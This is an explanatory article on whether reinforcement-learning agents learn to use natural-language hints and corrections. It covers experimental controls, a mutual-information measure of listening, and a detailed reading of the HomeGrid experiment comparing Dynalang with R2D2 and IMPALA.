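# Whether reinforcement-learning agents learn to use hints and corrections in natural language

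## How a learning agent is given language, and what counts as using it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act from rewards. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a score for the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total score. Nobody tells it which action was right, so it has to find out by trying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) points out that this can take millions or even billions of tries. Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to let people shorten the search by telling the agent, for example, where an object is, how a device opens, or that it is walking the wrong way.

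To an untrained agent, such advice is just more numbers in the input. To benefit from it, the agent has to learn which observations, events and actions the words refer to. This is called *grounding*, and the agent often has only its own experience to learn it from.

### Learning by trial and error

Take a simulated household robot whose job is to put a bowl on the dining table. At each step it receives an *observation*, here a camera image, and chooses one of eight *actions*: step forward, turn left, turn right, pull, slide, press, pick up, put down. The simulator answers with a *reward*, which is 1 when a bowl reaches the table and 0 at every other step. The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses, written $\pi(a \mid o)$: the probability of taking action $a$ after observing $o$. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected discounted sum of rewards,

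$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the attempt, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes a bowl delivered early worth more than one delivered late. One complete attempt is a *rollout*.

The camera shows one part of the flat at a time and does not show what is inside closed cupboards. Because of this *partial observation*, a single image is rarely enough to act on. The robot needs some memory of what it has seen and done, so $o$ here stands for the whole history of its observations and actions.

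Suppose the bowls are in one of four cupboards, and the cupboards open by a pull, a slide or a press. Both facts change from one attempt to the next, so memorising the answer is useless. There are twelve combinations of cupboard and motion, and only one produces a bowl. Trying actions to find out what they lead to is called *exploration*. The agent has to balance it against using what it already knows, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats that balance as a central problem of the field. Exploration is hard for this robot because the reward is *sparse*. If success takes seven particular actions in a row, an agent choosing at random among eight actions finds that sequence about once in two million attempts. Other routes would also work, so the real odds are better, but nearly every early attempt still ends in a zero, from which the robot learns nothing. When it does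 get a 1, it has to work out which of its many moves led to the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes this problem, temporal credit assignment, as the biggest one such an agent faces.

Agents also differ in what they learn from experience. A *model-free agent* learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict its environment. Other agents train a *world model*, a network that predicts future observations and rewards, and then improve their policy on rollouts simulated with it. Model-based agents tend to need less data but more computing, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, and in 2016 most algorithms in practical use were model-free. The difference could matter a good deal for language, because a sentence about where the bowls are can improve a world model's prediction of what is behind a door, even on an attempt that earns no reward.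 A model-free agent has to learn to use the sentence from the rewards its actions eventually earn.

### Instructions, hints and corrections

Now let someone talk to the robot. Its policy becomes $\pi(a \mid o, l)$, where $l$ is the language it has received so far.

"Put a bowl on the table" is an *instruction*, which sets the task and so determines what will earn reward. "The bowls are in the left-hand cupboard" is a *hint* about the state of the world, and it cuts the twelve combinations to three. "The cupboards slide open" is a hint about dynamics, or what an action leads to, and it cuts the twelve to four. "No, turn around" is a *correction*, a response to what the robot has just done.

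Hints are especially difficult to use because they usually don't name an action. Lin, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, give the example "I put the bowls away". A robot serving dinner should respond by going to the cupboard, while a robot cleaning up should leave the bowls alone and move on to the next chore. Because the right response to the same words depends on what the robot is doing, Lin and colleagues hypothesise that learning to map varied language directly to the best action is hard.

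Luketina and colleagues make a related distinction between *language-conditional* learning, where language is part of the task itself, and *language-assisted* learning, where the agent could manage without language but may learn faster with it. Instructions are language-conditional, while hints and corrections are mostly language-assisted, since the robot could find out the same things by opening every cupboard. "Go past the sink and slide open the last cupboard" fits both categories because it sets a goal and also reveals the layout and how the cupboard opens. Luketina and colleagues note that the categories overlap.

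Feedback can also be divided into *hindsight feedback*, which comments on past actions, and *foresight feedback*, which advises on the next one. A remark like "No, turn around" does a bit of both. Xi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generate both kinds using an expert program that has access to the full state of the simulator. They compare the agent's last action with the expert's to produce the hindsight remark ("You seem to be heading away from the right route"), and use the expert's choice for the coming step to produce the foresight remark. The two carry very different amounts of information. If all eight of the household robot's actions look equally good and only one is right, "that was a mistake" leaves seven candidates for the next time the same choice comes up, while "slide the door" leaves one.

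A more recent survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), sorts language by when it takes effect. It separates language that defines the task before the agent acts, language that guides one attempt without changing the agent afterwards, and language that permanently changes the agent through training. The same sentence can be used in any of these ways. The distinction matters for deciding whether an agent "uses" language, because an agent can benefit in training from words that its finished policy does not take as input.

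### Early work

The first advice-taking agents took suggestions written in a simple programming language rather than English. In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, Maclin and Shavlik let an observer watch the learner and write such suggestions, which their system inserted into the network that estimates how good each action is. Further training could then refine the advice. Their *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996) reported that good advice raised the expected reward at whatever stage of training it was given. *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) moved towards English, using simulated soccer in which three players had to keep the ball from two opponents. A rule such as "hold the ball if no opponent is within eight metres" added a fixed bonus of 2.0 to the estimated value of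 holding whenever its condition was met. Over five training runs per rule, three of the four rules led to longer possession than no advice, though the players did not learn noticeably faster. The fourth rule, against passing along the edges of the field, gave no consistent benefit. The players could also "unlearn" a rule by lowering their own estimate for the action it favoured. But the rules reached them in a formal coaching language, and the translator from English was a separate project that got about a third of new sentences completely right. The programmers had therefore already linked the advice to conditions and actions in the game, and the players had only to learn how far to follow it.

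In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) left much more of the grounding to the learner. Their program played the strategy game *Civilization II* with the official manual as an extra input. It learned from the game score alone which sentences were relevant and which words described situations or actions. For instance, it came to associate grassland squares with the words "city" and "build". In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017) used descriptions of good moves to steer exploration on unfamiliar maps of the arcade game *Frogger*, giving the advice less weight as the agent gained experience. When Luketina and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019, studies of instruction-following still outnumbered studies of language as assistance, and only a handful had tried to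 learn from unstructured descriptive text.

### Why a higher score is not enough

The obvious experiment is to train one agent with language and one without, and compare their scores. The manual-reading program won 53.7% of its games within the first hundred steps, against 26.1% for the best version without text. Branavan and colleagues also ran a third version that had the same network and manual, but with the manual's words shuffled into random positions, and it won 40.3%.

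About half of the 27.6-point gain remained when the manual's words were shuffled, so not all of it can be credited to reading. The other half, 13.4 points, is well outside the standard errors of roughly 3.5 points each, which is decent evidence that the program benefited from what the sentences said. The cause of the first half is less clear. The shuffled version had the same larger network as the text-reading program, which may have helped by itself. It also kept the manual's vocabulary, so individual words could still match labels in the game.

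Different controls exclude different explanations of this sort.

| Control | What the agent receives | Explanation it can exclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No language | No words in training or at test | The task never called for words |
| Task instruction only | The task, without hints or corrections | The gain comes from knowing the task |
| Language removed at test | Words in training, silence at test | The words did all their work in training |
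| Irrelevant language | Sentences of the same form, length and timing that tell nothing about this attempt | A bigger network, extra input or the mere arrival of a message causes the gain |
| False language | Sentences of the right form with wrong content | The agent reacts to the topic or tone and not to the claim |

The easiest of these is to run an agent with no language at all, which can show that language helped very little. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-control model on demonstrations with the instructions blanked out. Across 24 simulated tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the normal model, which received the instructions. (The models learned by imitating recorded behaviour, not by reinforcement learning, but the logic of the control is the same.) To an observer, the normal model would have appeared to be following its instructions,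 even though a model without any did almost as well.

A fair test of hints gives the task instruction to both the agent that receives hints and the baseline agent. A robot that may have to serve dinner or clean up fails without an instruction because it doesn't know which task to do. Comparing it with a robot that gets both the instruction and hints would attribute the instruction's effect to the hints. Xi and colleagues call one of their agents "No Language", but their data-collection procedure puts a task description at the start of every recorded attempt, so that agent does get the instruction and lacks only the feedback. Their comparison is therefore a better test of feedback than the agent's name suggests.

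When an agent scores lower after language is removed at test, the cause can be either the lost information or the unfamiliar input. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn of this in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. Neural networks are sensitive to inputs unlike those they trained on, so an agent that always received messages in training may do worse without them even if the messages were worthless. Branavan and colleagues avoided the problem by switching partway through the game to their text-free program, instead of giving the text-reading one blank input. With the manual available for only the first 50 of 100 steps, the combination won 53.3% of games, practically the same as with the manual throughout. The manual is written for beginners and mostly covers the opening, so one would expect it to help little after about that point.

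Irrelevant language used as a control has to match the real language closely, including in its timing. If a person says "no, turn around" only when the robot is moving away from the bowls, the robot can tell it has gone wrong just because somebody spoke, as it could from a beep. Replacing the correction with "the plates are blue" at the same moments keeps this timing signal, so any gain that disappears must have come from the words. Playing the irrelevant sentences at random moments would remove the timing signal too, and the experimenter could no longer tell whether the lost gain had come from the words or the timing.

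False hints are the strictest test of whether an agent understands language, because only an agent that acts on what a hint says will go to the wrong cupboard when the hint names it. An agent that is not misled is harder to interpret, since it may have ignored the hints or checked them against what it could see. The "disturbed" feedback in Xi and colleagues' robustness test mixes redundant, irrelevant and misleading sentences, so it can show whether bad language harms performance but not which kind the agent is resisting.

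### A measure of influence

All of these controls rely on the agent's score, which the language can affect only indirectly. It helps to measure directly how much the language changes what the agent does.

Researchers who study agents that invent their own signals ran into this problem early. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of that work, puts first the question of whether agents use their language in any meaningful way. Lowe and colleagues had already shown that messages can look like communication while barely affecting the receiver. They trained pairs of agents to play simple games in which each could send the other a message before acting. The messages came to predict the sender's next move, but the link was just as strong when the experimenters replaced every message with a random one before it reached the other player (0.198 against 0.202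 on their index, in the smallest games). The link arose because the senders' networks shared layers between choosing a message and choosing a move. Lowe and colleagues call a message's effect on the receiver *positive listening*, and they found next to none in about 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

For a policy $\pi(a \mid o, l)$ a natural measure of listening is the *conditional mutual information* between action and language, given the observation:

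$$I(A; L \mid O) = H(A \mid O) - H(A \mid O, L).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Picture an onlooker who has seen everything the robot has seen but has not heard the hint. $H(A \mid O)$ is this onlooker's average uncertainty about what the robot will do next, and $H(A \mid O, L)$ is what remains once the onlooker hears the hint too. The difference is the amount by which the words settle the action. Written out in terms of the policy it is

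$$I(A; L \mid O) = \sum_{o,l} p(o,l) \sum_a \pi(a \mid o,l)\, \log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid o,l)}{\bar\pi(a \mid o)}, \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_{l} p(l \mid o)\, \pi(a \mid o,l),$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the robot's average behaviour in that situation over all the things it might have heard. If the robot does the same whatever it hears, every logarithm is zero and so is the measure. If a hint names one of four equally likely cupboards and the robot always goes to the one named, the measure, with $A$ as the choice of cupboard, is 2 bits, the most that a choice among four can give.

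The condition "given the observation" is needed because the right response to a hint can depend on what the agent observes. Suppose the robot hears that the bowls are in the left-hand cupboard. It should turn left if it entered the kitchen from the hall, but right if it entered from the balcony opposite. Averaged over both entrances, the hint doesn't help predict the turn, so the plain mutual information $I(A; L)$ is zero even if the robot uses the hint perfectly. Lowe and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier measure of listening, which averaged over games with different payoffs and so missed any agent that combined the message with the situation.

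$O$ must also include the robot's memory. If the robot saw the bowls in the left-hand cupboard a minute ago and then hears that they are there, it will go left, and the hint will look influential to an experimenter who conditions only on the current image. The safest procedure is to intervene by holding the robot's situation and history fixed at one moment, feeding it each possible sentence in turn, and comparing the resulting action probabilities. Lowe and colleagues' *causal influence of communication* works this way. It measures only the effect on the next action, which suited games that end after one move. A household hint may change nothing until the robot reaches the kitchen thirty steps later, so $A$ then has to represent a sequence of actions.

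Mutual information can also be split into parts. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) uses the identity $I(A; O, L) = I(A; O) + I(A; L \mid O)$ to separate what the scene $O$ tells us about the action $A$ from what the words $L$ add. When the words can be guessed from the scene, as *APT* (2026) finds is common in robot training data, they can add little, so a low $I(A; L \mid O)$ may reflect the situation more than the agent.

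### Three hard cases

A robot trained with hints can end up better than one trained without them and still ignore hints at test. Early hints can lead it to its first rewards, and from those it can learn lasting skills, such as how to carry a bowl and how to search cupboards in a sensible order. Harrison and colleagues' *Frogger* agent is designed to rely less and less on its advice. At test the measure is zero for a robot that ignores hints, which seems right for the finished policy, since the robot will search even when told where the bowls are. But the training did use the language. This gain is called *internalising feedback*, which means doing better after training even when no feedback is given, and it is tested by comparing agents trained with and without feedback when neither receives any. Because a robot can score high on the measure early in training and zero at the end, a score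 should always be reported with the point in training at which it was taken.

A robot that hears "slide the left-hand door now" and slides the left-hand door uses language by any reasonable definition. Its actions depend heavily on the words, its score is excellent, and it would follow a false command just as readily. Yet it needs to know only which phrase goes with which movement, because the speaker has already worked out where the bowls are and how the door opens. The unconditional measure $I(A; L)$, which was misleading in the previous example, is useful here. It is high for a robot that obeys commands, because the phrase predicts the movement in any kitchen. For the robot with two entrances, it is zero while $I(A; L \mid O)$ is large, which can only happen if the robot combines what it hears with what it sees. A gain from obeying foresight feedback is therefore weaker evidence of grounding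 than an equal gain from hearing "I put the bowls away".

The worst case for the measure is a robot that listens closely and gets it wrong. Say the cupboards stand in a ring and the robot has learned to read the name of each as the name of the next one along. Its behaviour depends on the hint as much as that of a perfect listener, and mutual information cannot tell them apart, since it registers that actions vary with words and is blind to whether they vary in the right way. Simple arithmetic for four imaginary robots, each allowed to open one cupboard per attempt, shows what can:

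| Robot | $I(A; L \mid O)$ | Success, true hint | Success, random hint | Success, false hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the hint | 0 bits | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Follows it half the time, otherwise guesses | 0.45 bits | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Always follows it | 2 bits | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Always goes one cupboard too far | 2 bits | 0% | 25% | 33% |

The misreading robot does worse with true hints than with random or false ones, which a robot that understood the words would not do.

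A workable definition of using a hint therefore has two parts. The words must change what the agent does when everything else it has perceived is held fixed, and that change must make it do better with true hints than with uninformative ones of the same form. Language may influence a trained agent without helping it. In Lin and colleagues' household simulation, HomeGrid, one model-free agent's score fell as it received more kinds of language. The score alone doesn't show whether the agent misread the hints or whether the extra words made everything else harder to learn. Freezing the agent mid-task and swapping the sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

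## The HomeGrid experiment with three kinds of hint

Lin and colleagues built HomeGrid, a household simulation, because most standard test environments for reinforcement learning contain no language beyond instructions. They posted the experiment in 2023 and presented it at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2024. Their agent, Dynalang, learns a world model that predicts future images, words and rewards. They compared it with two model-free agents, and trained each agent with the task alone and with the task plus one kind of hint.

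### The house and its tasks

The house is a grid of cells divided into a living room, a dining room and a kitchen, each with a different floor texture. The agent sees only an image of the 3×3 block of cells around it. That is less than a tenth of the house, which had more than 100 cells before Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024) shrank the map to 10×10 for *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*.

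HomeGrid has four kinds of object (bottle, fruit, papers, plates) and three kinds of bin (blue for recycling, black for trash, green for compost). Each episode starts with two objects and two bins in random positions, and each bin has an even chance of starting open. The agent can carry one object at a time. It has ten actions: four movements, "pick up", "drop", "get" (which takes an object out of an open bin), and "pedal", "grasp" and "lift" (three ways of trying to open a closed bin).

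In each episode, the simulator randomly selects whether pedal, grasp or lift will open each bin. A wrong action breaks the bin. One of the two bins recovers after five steps, while the other stays broken permanently. At every step, each object has a 5% chance of moving to a new random position, and new objects can appear.

The 38 tasks come from five templates: find an object or bin (7 versions), get an object (4), put an object in a bin (12), move an object to a room (12) and open a bin (3). The agent earns a reward of 1 for each task it finishes and immediately gets a new task, until the episode ends after 100 steps. The score for an episode is therefore the number of tasks finished.

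### The hints

| Hint type | Wording | What the agent must do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future observations | "[object or bin] is in the [room]"; "i moved the [object] to the [room]"; "there will be [object] in the [room] later" | Search the house |
| Dynamics | "[action] to open the [bin]" | Try the three actions and risk breaking the bin |
| Corrections | "no, turn around" | Find its way unaided |

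The sentence with "later" refers to an object that will appear five steps afterwards. The correction applies when the agent is further from the object or bin it currently needs than it was one step earlier.

A script fills in these templates from the simulator's record of where everything is. In their conference talk, Lin and colleagues illustrated the dynamics hints with "You need to press the pedal to open the trash can", but the actual template is shorter and its wording never varies. The templates can produce 45 sentences about locations, 9 about bins and 1 correction. Adding the 38 tasks brings HomeGrid's entire language to 93 sentences.

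The agent receives each sentence at a rate of one *token* (a word or a piece of one) per step and has to keep acting while the sentence comes in, so "no, turn around" takes about four steps to arrive. If no sentence is in progress, the script may start one. It repeats the task every 20 steps, announces objects that have just moved or appeared, and otherwise gives hints of whichever type the experiment allows. When a correction applies, the script gives it with probability 0.1. A new task cuts off any sentence in progress.

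Unlike the other hints, dynamics hints hold for the whole episode, so the script presents them in random order before the agent can move, up to a limit of 28 tokens.

The agent isn't told what the hints mean. In HomeGrid each token is a list of 32,100 numbers, all zero except for a single 1 that marks its place in the vocabulary, so to an untrained agent "kitchen" is no more similar to "living room" than to "lift". Lin and colleagues used word representations from a pretrained language model in some of their other environments, and those do capture such similarities. The agent also gets no label linking a sentence to the thing it describes, which may be several rooms away and many steps in the future.

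### One episode with and without hints

In an invented episode that follows these rules, the agent starts in the living room and its task is "put the bottle in the recycling bin". The bottle is in the kitchen. The recycling bin is in the dining room. It is closed and opens with a lift.

An agent given only the task has to walk around until the bottle comes within its nine-cell view, and the bottle may move elsewhere before that happens. Then it has to find the bin and choose between pedal, grasp and lift, though the image doesn't show which one works. After a wrong choice, the agent loses five steps and can try again if this is the bin that recovers, but with the other bin it can never put the bottle in. As Lin and colleagues describe the rules, a new task comes only when the old one is complete, so one wrong guess at that bin would make the agent lose every remaining reward in the episode.

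A location hint shortens the first search. The agent is already walking when "the bottle is in the kitchen" begins to arrive, and the useful word comes last. The agent can then go to the kitchen if it has learned what the floor there looks like and associates it with that word, but it still has to search the room. The script could just as well have picked a sentence about the other bin, which would not help with this task.

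The agent receives a dynamics hint, such as "lift to open the recycling bin", before it takes its first step. The hint doesn't make the bottle easier to find. But when the agent reaches the bin, perhaps forty steps later, it can open the bin on the first attempt if it still remembers which action works.

Corrections help in another way, by giving the agent information about the location of an object it has never seen. If the agent heads towards the dining room and away from the bottle, each step has a one-in-ten chance of making the script start the phrase "no, turn around". The script can do this because it has access to the bottle's location. But if the agent has already turned by the time the phrase is complete, obeying it would send the agent the wrong way again.

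### Results after 50 million steps

Each agent trained for 50 million steps, or about half a million episodes. Dynalang scored higher with every hint type than with the task instructions alone. Of the two model-free agents, IMPALA struggled to learn the tasks at all. R2D2 learned from the task instructions and the corrections, but its score dropped with more varied language.

Lin and colleagues published the scores only as charts, and no source gives the numbers. The reward axis in their talk is marked at 0, 3 and 6, so the agents finished at most a handful of tasks per episode. An agent that finished six tasks in 100 steps would average about 17 steps per task.

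Lin and colleagues ran four conditions: the task alone, and the task with location hints, with dynamics hints, or with corrections. None combined the hint types, so the phrase "more varied language" can mislead. R2D2's decline means that it did worse when trained with one type of hint than when trained separately with none. Neither that decline nor Dynalang's success shows how an agent copes with several types at once.

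In the 2023 version of the paper, Lin and colleagues hypothesize that true and relevant information can lower a score because the extra language makes it harder for model-free agents to learn to process their observations. The tokens change at nearly every step, many concern things the current task doesn't need, and R2D2 can learn which inputs matter only from the rewards. The explanation also fits R2D2's success with corrections, since "no, turn around", unlike most hints, relates directly to the agent's last move and to the current task.

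They did check some other explanations for Dynalang's advantage. They gave the model-free agents whole-sentence representations from a pretrained model instead of single tokens, but this brought no consistent improvement across their environments. They also trained R2D2 to reconstruct its current image and words as well as to earn rewards, and this didn't help either, which makes it less likely that Dynalang's advantage comes simply from having to reproduce its inputs.

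Size is harder to rule out as an explanation. On HomeGrid, Dynalang had 281 million adjustable parameters, R2D2 had 27 million and IMPALA had 10 million. Lin and colleagues tried larger versions of both model-free agents and found that they did no better, but the largest had 37 million parameters, less than a seventh of Dynalang's size.

Dynalang also outscored R2D2 and IMPALA when all three were given only the task, so better use of hints can't explain all of its lead in the hint conditions. Comparing each agent with itself, with and without hints, is more informative because the network size stays the same. In that comparison, Dynalang gained from all three types of hint, and R2D2 gained from corrections at most. IMPALA's results are weak evidence about hints either way, because an agent that can't reliably carry a bottle to a bin would score badly even if it knew exactly where the bin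 was.

Lin and colleagues also examined Dynalang's world model by turning its imagined rollouts into pictures. In one example, the agent had been told that the papers and the bottle were in the living room, and its task was to get the papers. The model generated different futures for the same sequence of actions. In one, the papers were on the table and the model predicted a reward for picking them up, while in another, the bottle was on the table and the model predicted no reward. Both futures agree with the hint, which gave the room but not the exact spot. In another example, the agent had seen plates on the kitchen counter, and the model predicted "kitchen" as the most likely next word after "the plates are in the".

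These pictures are the most direct evidence that Dynalang connected the words to things in the house, because they show what it predicted and not just how well it scored. But they are a few chosen examples, which Lin and colleagues call qualitative. A stronger test would have kept the history and the actions the same, changed "living room" to "kitchen" in the hint, and counted how often the imagined bottle moved to the kitchen.

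### What the comparison rules out

HomeGrid avoids several problems that make language experiments hard to interpret. Every agent gets the task instruction, which a fair test of hints requires. The rules of the house are the same in all four conditions, so a bin needs its particular action whether or not a hint mentions it. The positions and opening actions are redrawn each episode, so memorising them is useless.

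The agent could also, in principle, find out everything in the hints by acting. The project page describes them as "helpful but not required to solve tasks". This is true of hints about locations, but less true of hints about the bin that never recovers, where the agent gets only one attempt. An agent without hints can discover that it chose the wrong pedal, but by then it is too late to use that bin. The section on exploration discusses how much a hint is worth in such a case, compared with trying.

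The three hint types do not provide equally good evidence that an agent understands words. Dynamics hints provide the best. They arrive before the agent moves and in random order, so their timing reveals nothing about the bins. The only way to learn from them that the recycling bin needs a lift is to connect "lift" and "recycling" with the right action and the right bin. If Dynalang's gain in this condition is real, the natural explanation is that it made use of what the sentences said. (Having more text to predict might conceivably have improved its world model in some general way. A run with the bins and actions mismatched at random would have settled that.)

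Location hints come close behind. A few of them carry information in their timing, because the script announces an object's move when it happens. An agent could therefore learn that a burst of tokens means something has changed, but it would still need the words to know what had moved and where.

The evidence on corrections is much weaker. HomeGrid has only one correction, "turn around", and its wording never changes, so a beep at the same moments would have worked as well. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, credits Dynalang with learning to associate descriptions, instructions and corrections with their consequences, without explicit supervision. For corrections, the HomeGrid result supports this only for a single fixed signal. It does not show whether Dynalang could tell "turn around" from "go left", because HomeGrid never used "go left" as a correction.

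### Two runs and 93 sentences

Lin and colleagues trained each agent in each condition with two *seeds* (runs that differ only in their random starting point and random events). Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot from run to run, and two runs give a poor idea of how much. The agreement between the three hint types is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are compared with the same pair of task-only runs. If hints made no difference, the task-only condition would still come last of the four a quarter of the time by chance. The evidence for a real effect therefore depends on the size of the gaps, which are available only as bars and curves. Liu and colleagues provide some support. Over five seeds, their related agent also did better with more information on their smaller map, although a language model read the information and set goals for the agent.

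The agents were also tested only on sentences they had trained on. There were just 93 sentences, so each agent saw every one many times over half a million episodes. Dynalang could have learned each sentence as a unit, without learning that "kitchen" means the same thing in "the plates are in the kitchen" and "move the bottle to the kitchen". An easy check would have been to leave a few combinations out of training, such as every sentence that puts the fruit in the dining room, and use them at test. The wording did not vary either, although Xi and colleagues later expanded each template to 70 phrasings when they adapted HomeGrid for their own experiments.

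Results from another game, Messenger, give some reason to expect that Dynalang would have struggled. In this grid game, the agent must read a manual to learn which character carries a message, which should receive it and which is an enemy. Lin and colleagues trained Dynalang on Messenger but reported scores only on the training games, because generalisation was not their focus. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, retrained Dynalang with the published code and settings and tested it on games it had not seen. Over five seeds, its win rate was close to zero at all three reported stages of difficulty. Their own system, which has a built-in mechanism for matching each sentence to a character on the grid, won every unseen game at the easiest stage, so those games were winnable.

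The Messenger result does not carry over directly to HomeGrid. The new Messenger games changed the wording and also put familiar characters in new combinations and roles, and any of these changes could have caused the failure. Still, the result shows that Dynalang can learn to do well with a set of texts and fail almost completely when both the texts and the situations are new. The HomeGrid scores don't show whether something similar would happen there, because training and evaluation used the same sentences.

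The experiment also had no deliberately false hints. Every hint was true when the script began it, but because the objects keep moving, some hints went out of date before the agent could act on them. At a 5% chance per step, an object is more likely than not to have moved after 14 steps ($1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$), although it may have landed in the same room. An agent with the best policy would trust a fresh hint more than an old one, and give up on a room sooner if the hint about it was old. Lin and colleagues do not report whether Dynalang did this. They could have used their recorded episodes for a rough false-hint test, without running new ones, by comparing the agent's behavior after hints that were still true with its behavior after hints that had gone out of date.

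Finally, all the language these agents received came from a script rather than a person. The script's information about where objects are and which bin has to be lifted open is always correct, and it always calls the kitchen "the kitchen". Someone at home might say "it's over there" or "try the other one", or might mention the recycling bin while thinking of the compost. The HomeGrid experiment does not show how any of the three agents would cope with that.

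## Learning what a hint means from reward or from prediction

In HomeGrid, R2D2 and Dynalang received the same hints, but only Dynalang did better with every kind of hint. Lin and colleagues expected a result like this because R2D2 learns about words only from reward, while Dynalang also learns about them from prediction.

### Why hints are hard to learn from reward

The right response to "I put the bowls away" depends on the robot's task, so the sentence and the best action are only weakly correlated across tasks. This doesn't fully explain why learning from reward is hard, because a policy also receives the task and could learn a separate response for each one. But HomeGrid has 38 tasks and 45 location sentences, which makes 1,710 pairs, and the right response can change from pair to pair. What a sentence implies about the house stays the same. For example, "the bottle is in the kitchen"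 makes a bottle in the kitchen likelier during all 38 tasks. A predictor therefore has 45 meanings to learn, while a policy has up to 1,710 responses to learn. This count exaggerates the gap, because a network that can fetch bottles from the kitchen probably needs less practice with fruit, though only an experiment could show how much less.

Rewards are also rare. An agent that finishes six HomeGrid tasks in 100 steps gets six non-zero rewards, and each one depends on a long series of moves, only part of which was reacting to the hint. *Improving Policy Learning via Language Dynamics Distillation* (2022) says that reinforcement learning struggles to connect complex language to observations because rewards are sparse and delayed.

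A predictor gets feedback at every step by comparing its predictions with the new image, word and reward. But this feedback helps it learn what hints mean only to the extent that some of the feedback depends on the words. A HomeGrid image consists of 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours), most of which represent floors and furniture. A model could become very good at predicting images without using the hints if they improve only a few of its predictions.

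Prediction also has the advantage of covering several kinds of language. In their conference talk, Lin and colleagues give the examples "The refrigerator is behind you", which helps an agent predict what it will see if it turns around, and "If you press the black button, the microwave will open", which helps it predict what an action will do. An instruction such as "Microwave the bread" helps it predict which outcome will earn a reward.

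The predictions help only if they change what the agent does. They can in Dynalang, because the policy's only input is the world model's internal state.

### How Dynalang works

Dynalang extends DreamerV3, an existing agent that learns a world model from images and improves its policy on simulated experience. At each step $t$ it receives an image $x_t$ and one token $l_t$. An *encoder* compresses the two into a code $z_t$, and a *recurrent state* $h_t$ carries information from earlier steps. The world model has three parts:

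$$(a_{t-1}, h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}) \xrightarrow{\text{seq}} (h_t, \hat z_t), \qquad (h_t, x_t, l_t) \xrightarrow{\text{enc}} z_t, \qquad (h_t, z_t) \xrightarrow{\text{dec}} (\hat r_t, \hat c_t, \hat x_t, \hat l_t).$$

The sequence model, seq, uses the previous code, state and action to update the state and predict the next code, $\hat z_t$, before the new image and token come in. The encoder then produces the actual code, $z_t$, and the decoder estimates the image, the token, the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues.

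Training minimises the sum of two losses. The *representation loss* keeps the code informative:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{repr}} = \|\hat x_t - x_t\|^2 + \text{CE}(\hat l_t, l_t) + \text{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t) + \text{CE}(\hat c_t, c_t) + 0.1\,\max\!\big(1,\, D_{\text{KL}}[z_t \,\|\, \text{sg}(\hat z_t)]\big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives a low probability to what actually occurred. The *prediction loss* makes the sequence model look ahead:

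$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} = 0.5\,\max\!\big(1,\, D_{\text{KL}}[\text{sg}(z_t) \,\|\, \hat z_t]\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the predicted and actual distributions over codes are, and sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the quantity inside it as fixed. The prediction loss therefore improves only the prediction. The last term of the representation loss holds the prediction fixed and nudges the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. Giving this term a smaller weight makes sense because an encoder under strong pressure to be predictable could discard whatever is surprising. The "max" stops training from further reducing differences that are already below 1 nat, or about 1.4 bits.

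The policy and a second network, the *critic*, both read only $h_t$ and $z_t$. They train on imagined rollouts, which start from recorded situations and run for 15 steps. At each of these the policy picks an action, the sequence model predicts the next code, and the model reads off the expected reward from it, without ever drawing an image or writing out a word. The critic, $V$, estimates how much reward will follow from a given state, including reward beyond the 15 steps. The training target for an imagined step is

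$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big[V_{t+1} + \lambda\,(R_{t+1} - V_{t+1})\big],$$

where $V_{t+1}$ is the critic's estimate for the next imagined state and $\lambda$ sets how far the imagined rewards further on can correct it. Actions that lead to a higher $R_t$ than the critic expected become more likely. In the real environment, Dynalang doesn't search through possible futures before it moves. It updates its state with the latest image and token and samples an action.

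Dynalang still learns *what to do* from reward, most of it predicted by its world model. Unlike in R2D2, that world model can infer what a hint implies before the policy receives it.

### How "the bottle is in the living room" acquires a meaning

At the start of training, "bottle" is an arbitrary symbol. The language term in the representation loss soon trains the encoder to record which token has arrived, but the encoder can do this without learning what the word means, just as a person can copy a sentence in a script they can't read.

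The agent has to learn the meaning from the prediction loss. Suppose it receives the sentence and, twenty steps later, walks into the living room and sees a bottle. If the recurrent state has lost the sentence, and the bottle is equally likely to be in any of three rooms, the model gives this room a probability of one third. If the state has kept the sentence and connects it with this kind of floor, the probability is close to one. Keeping the sentence therefore lowers the prediction loss by up to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, though the model still can't predict the bottle's exact position. Training uses recorded stretches of 256 steps, so an error at the living-room door can adjust how the network stored the word "bottle" twenty steps before.

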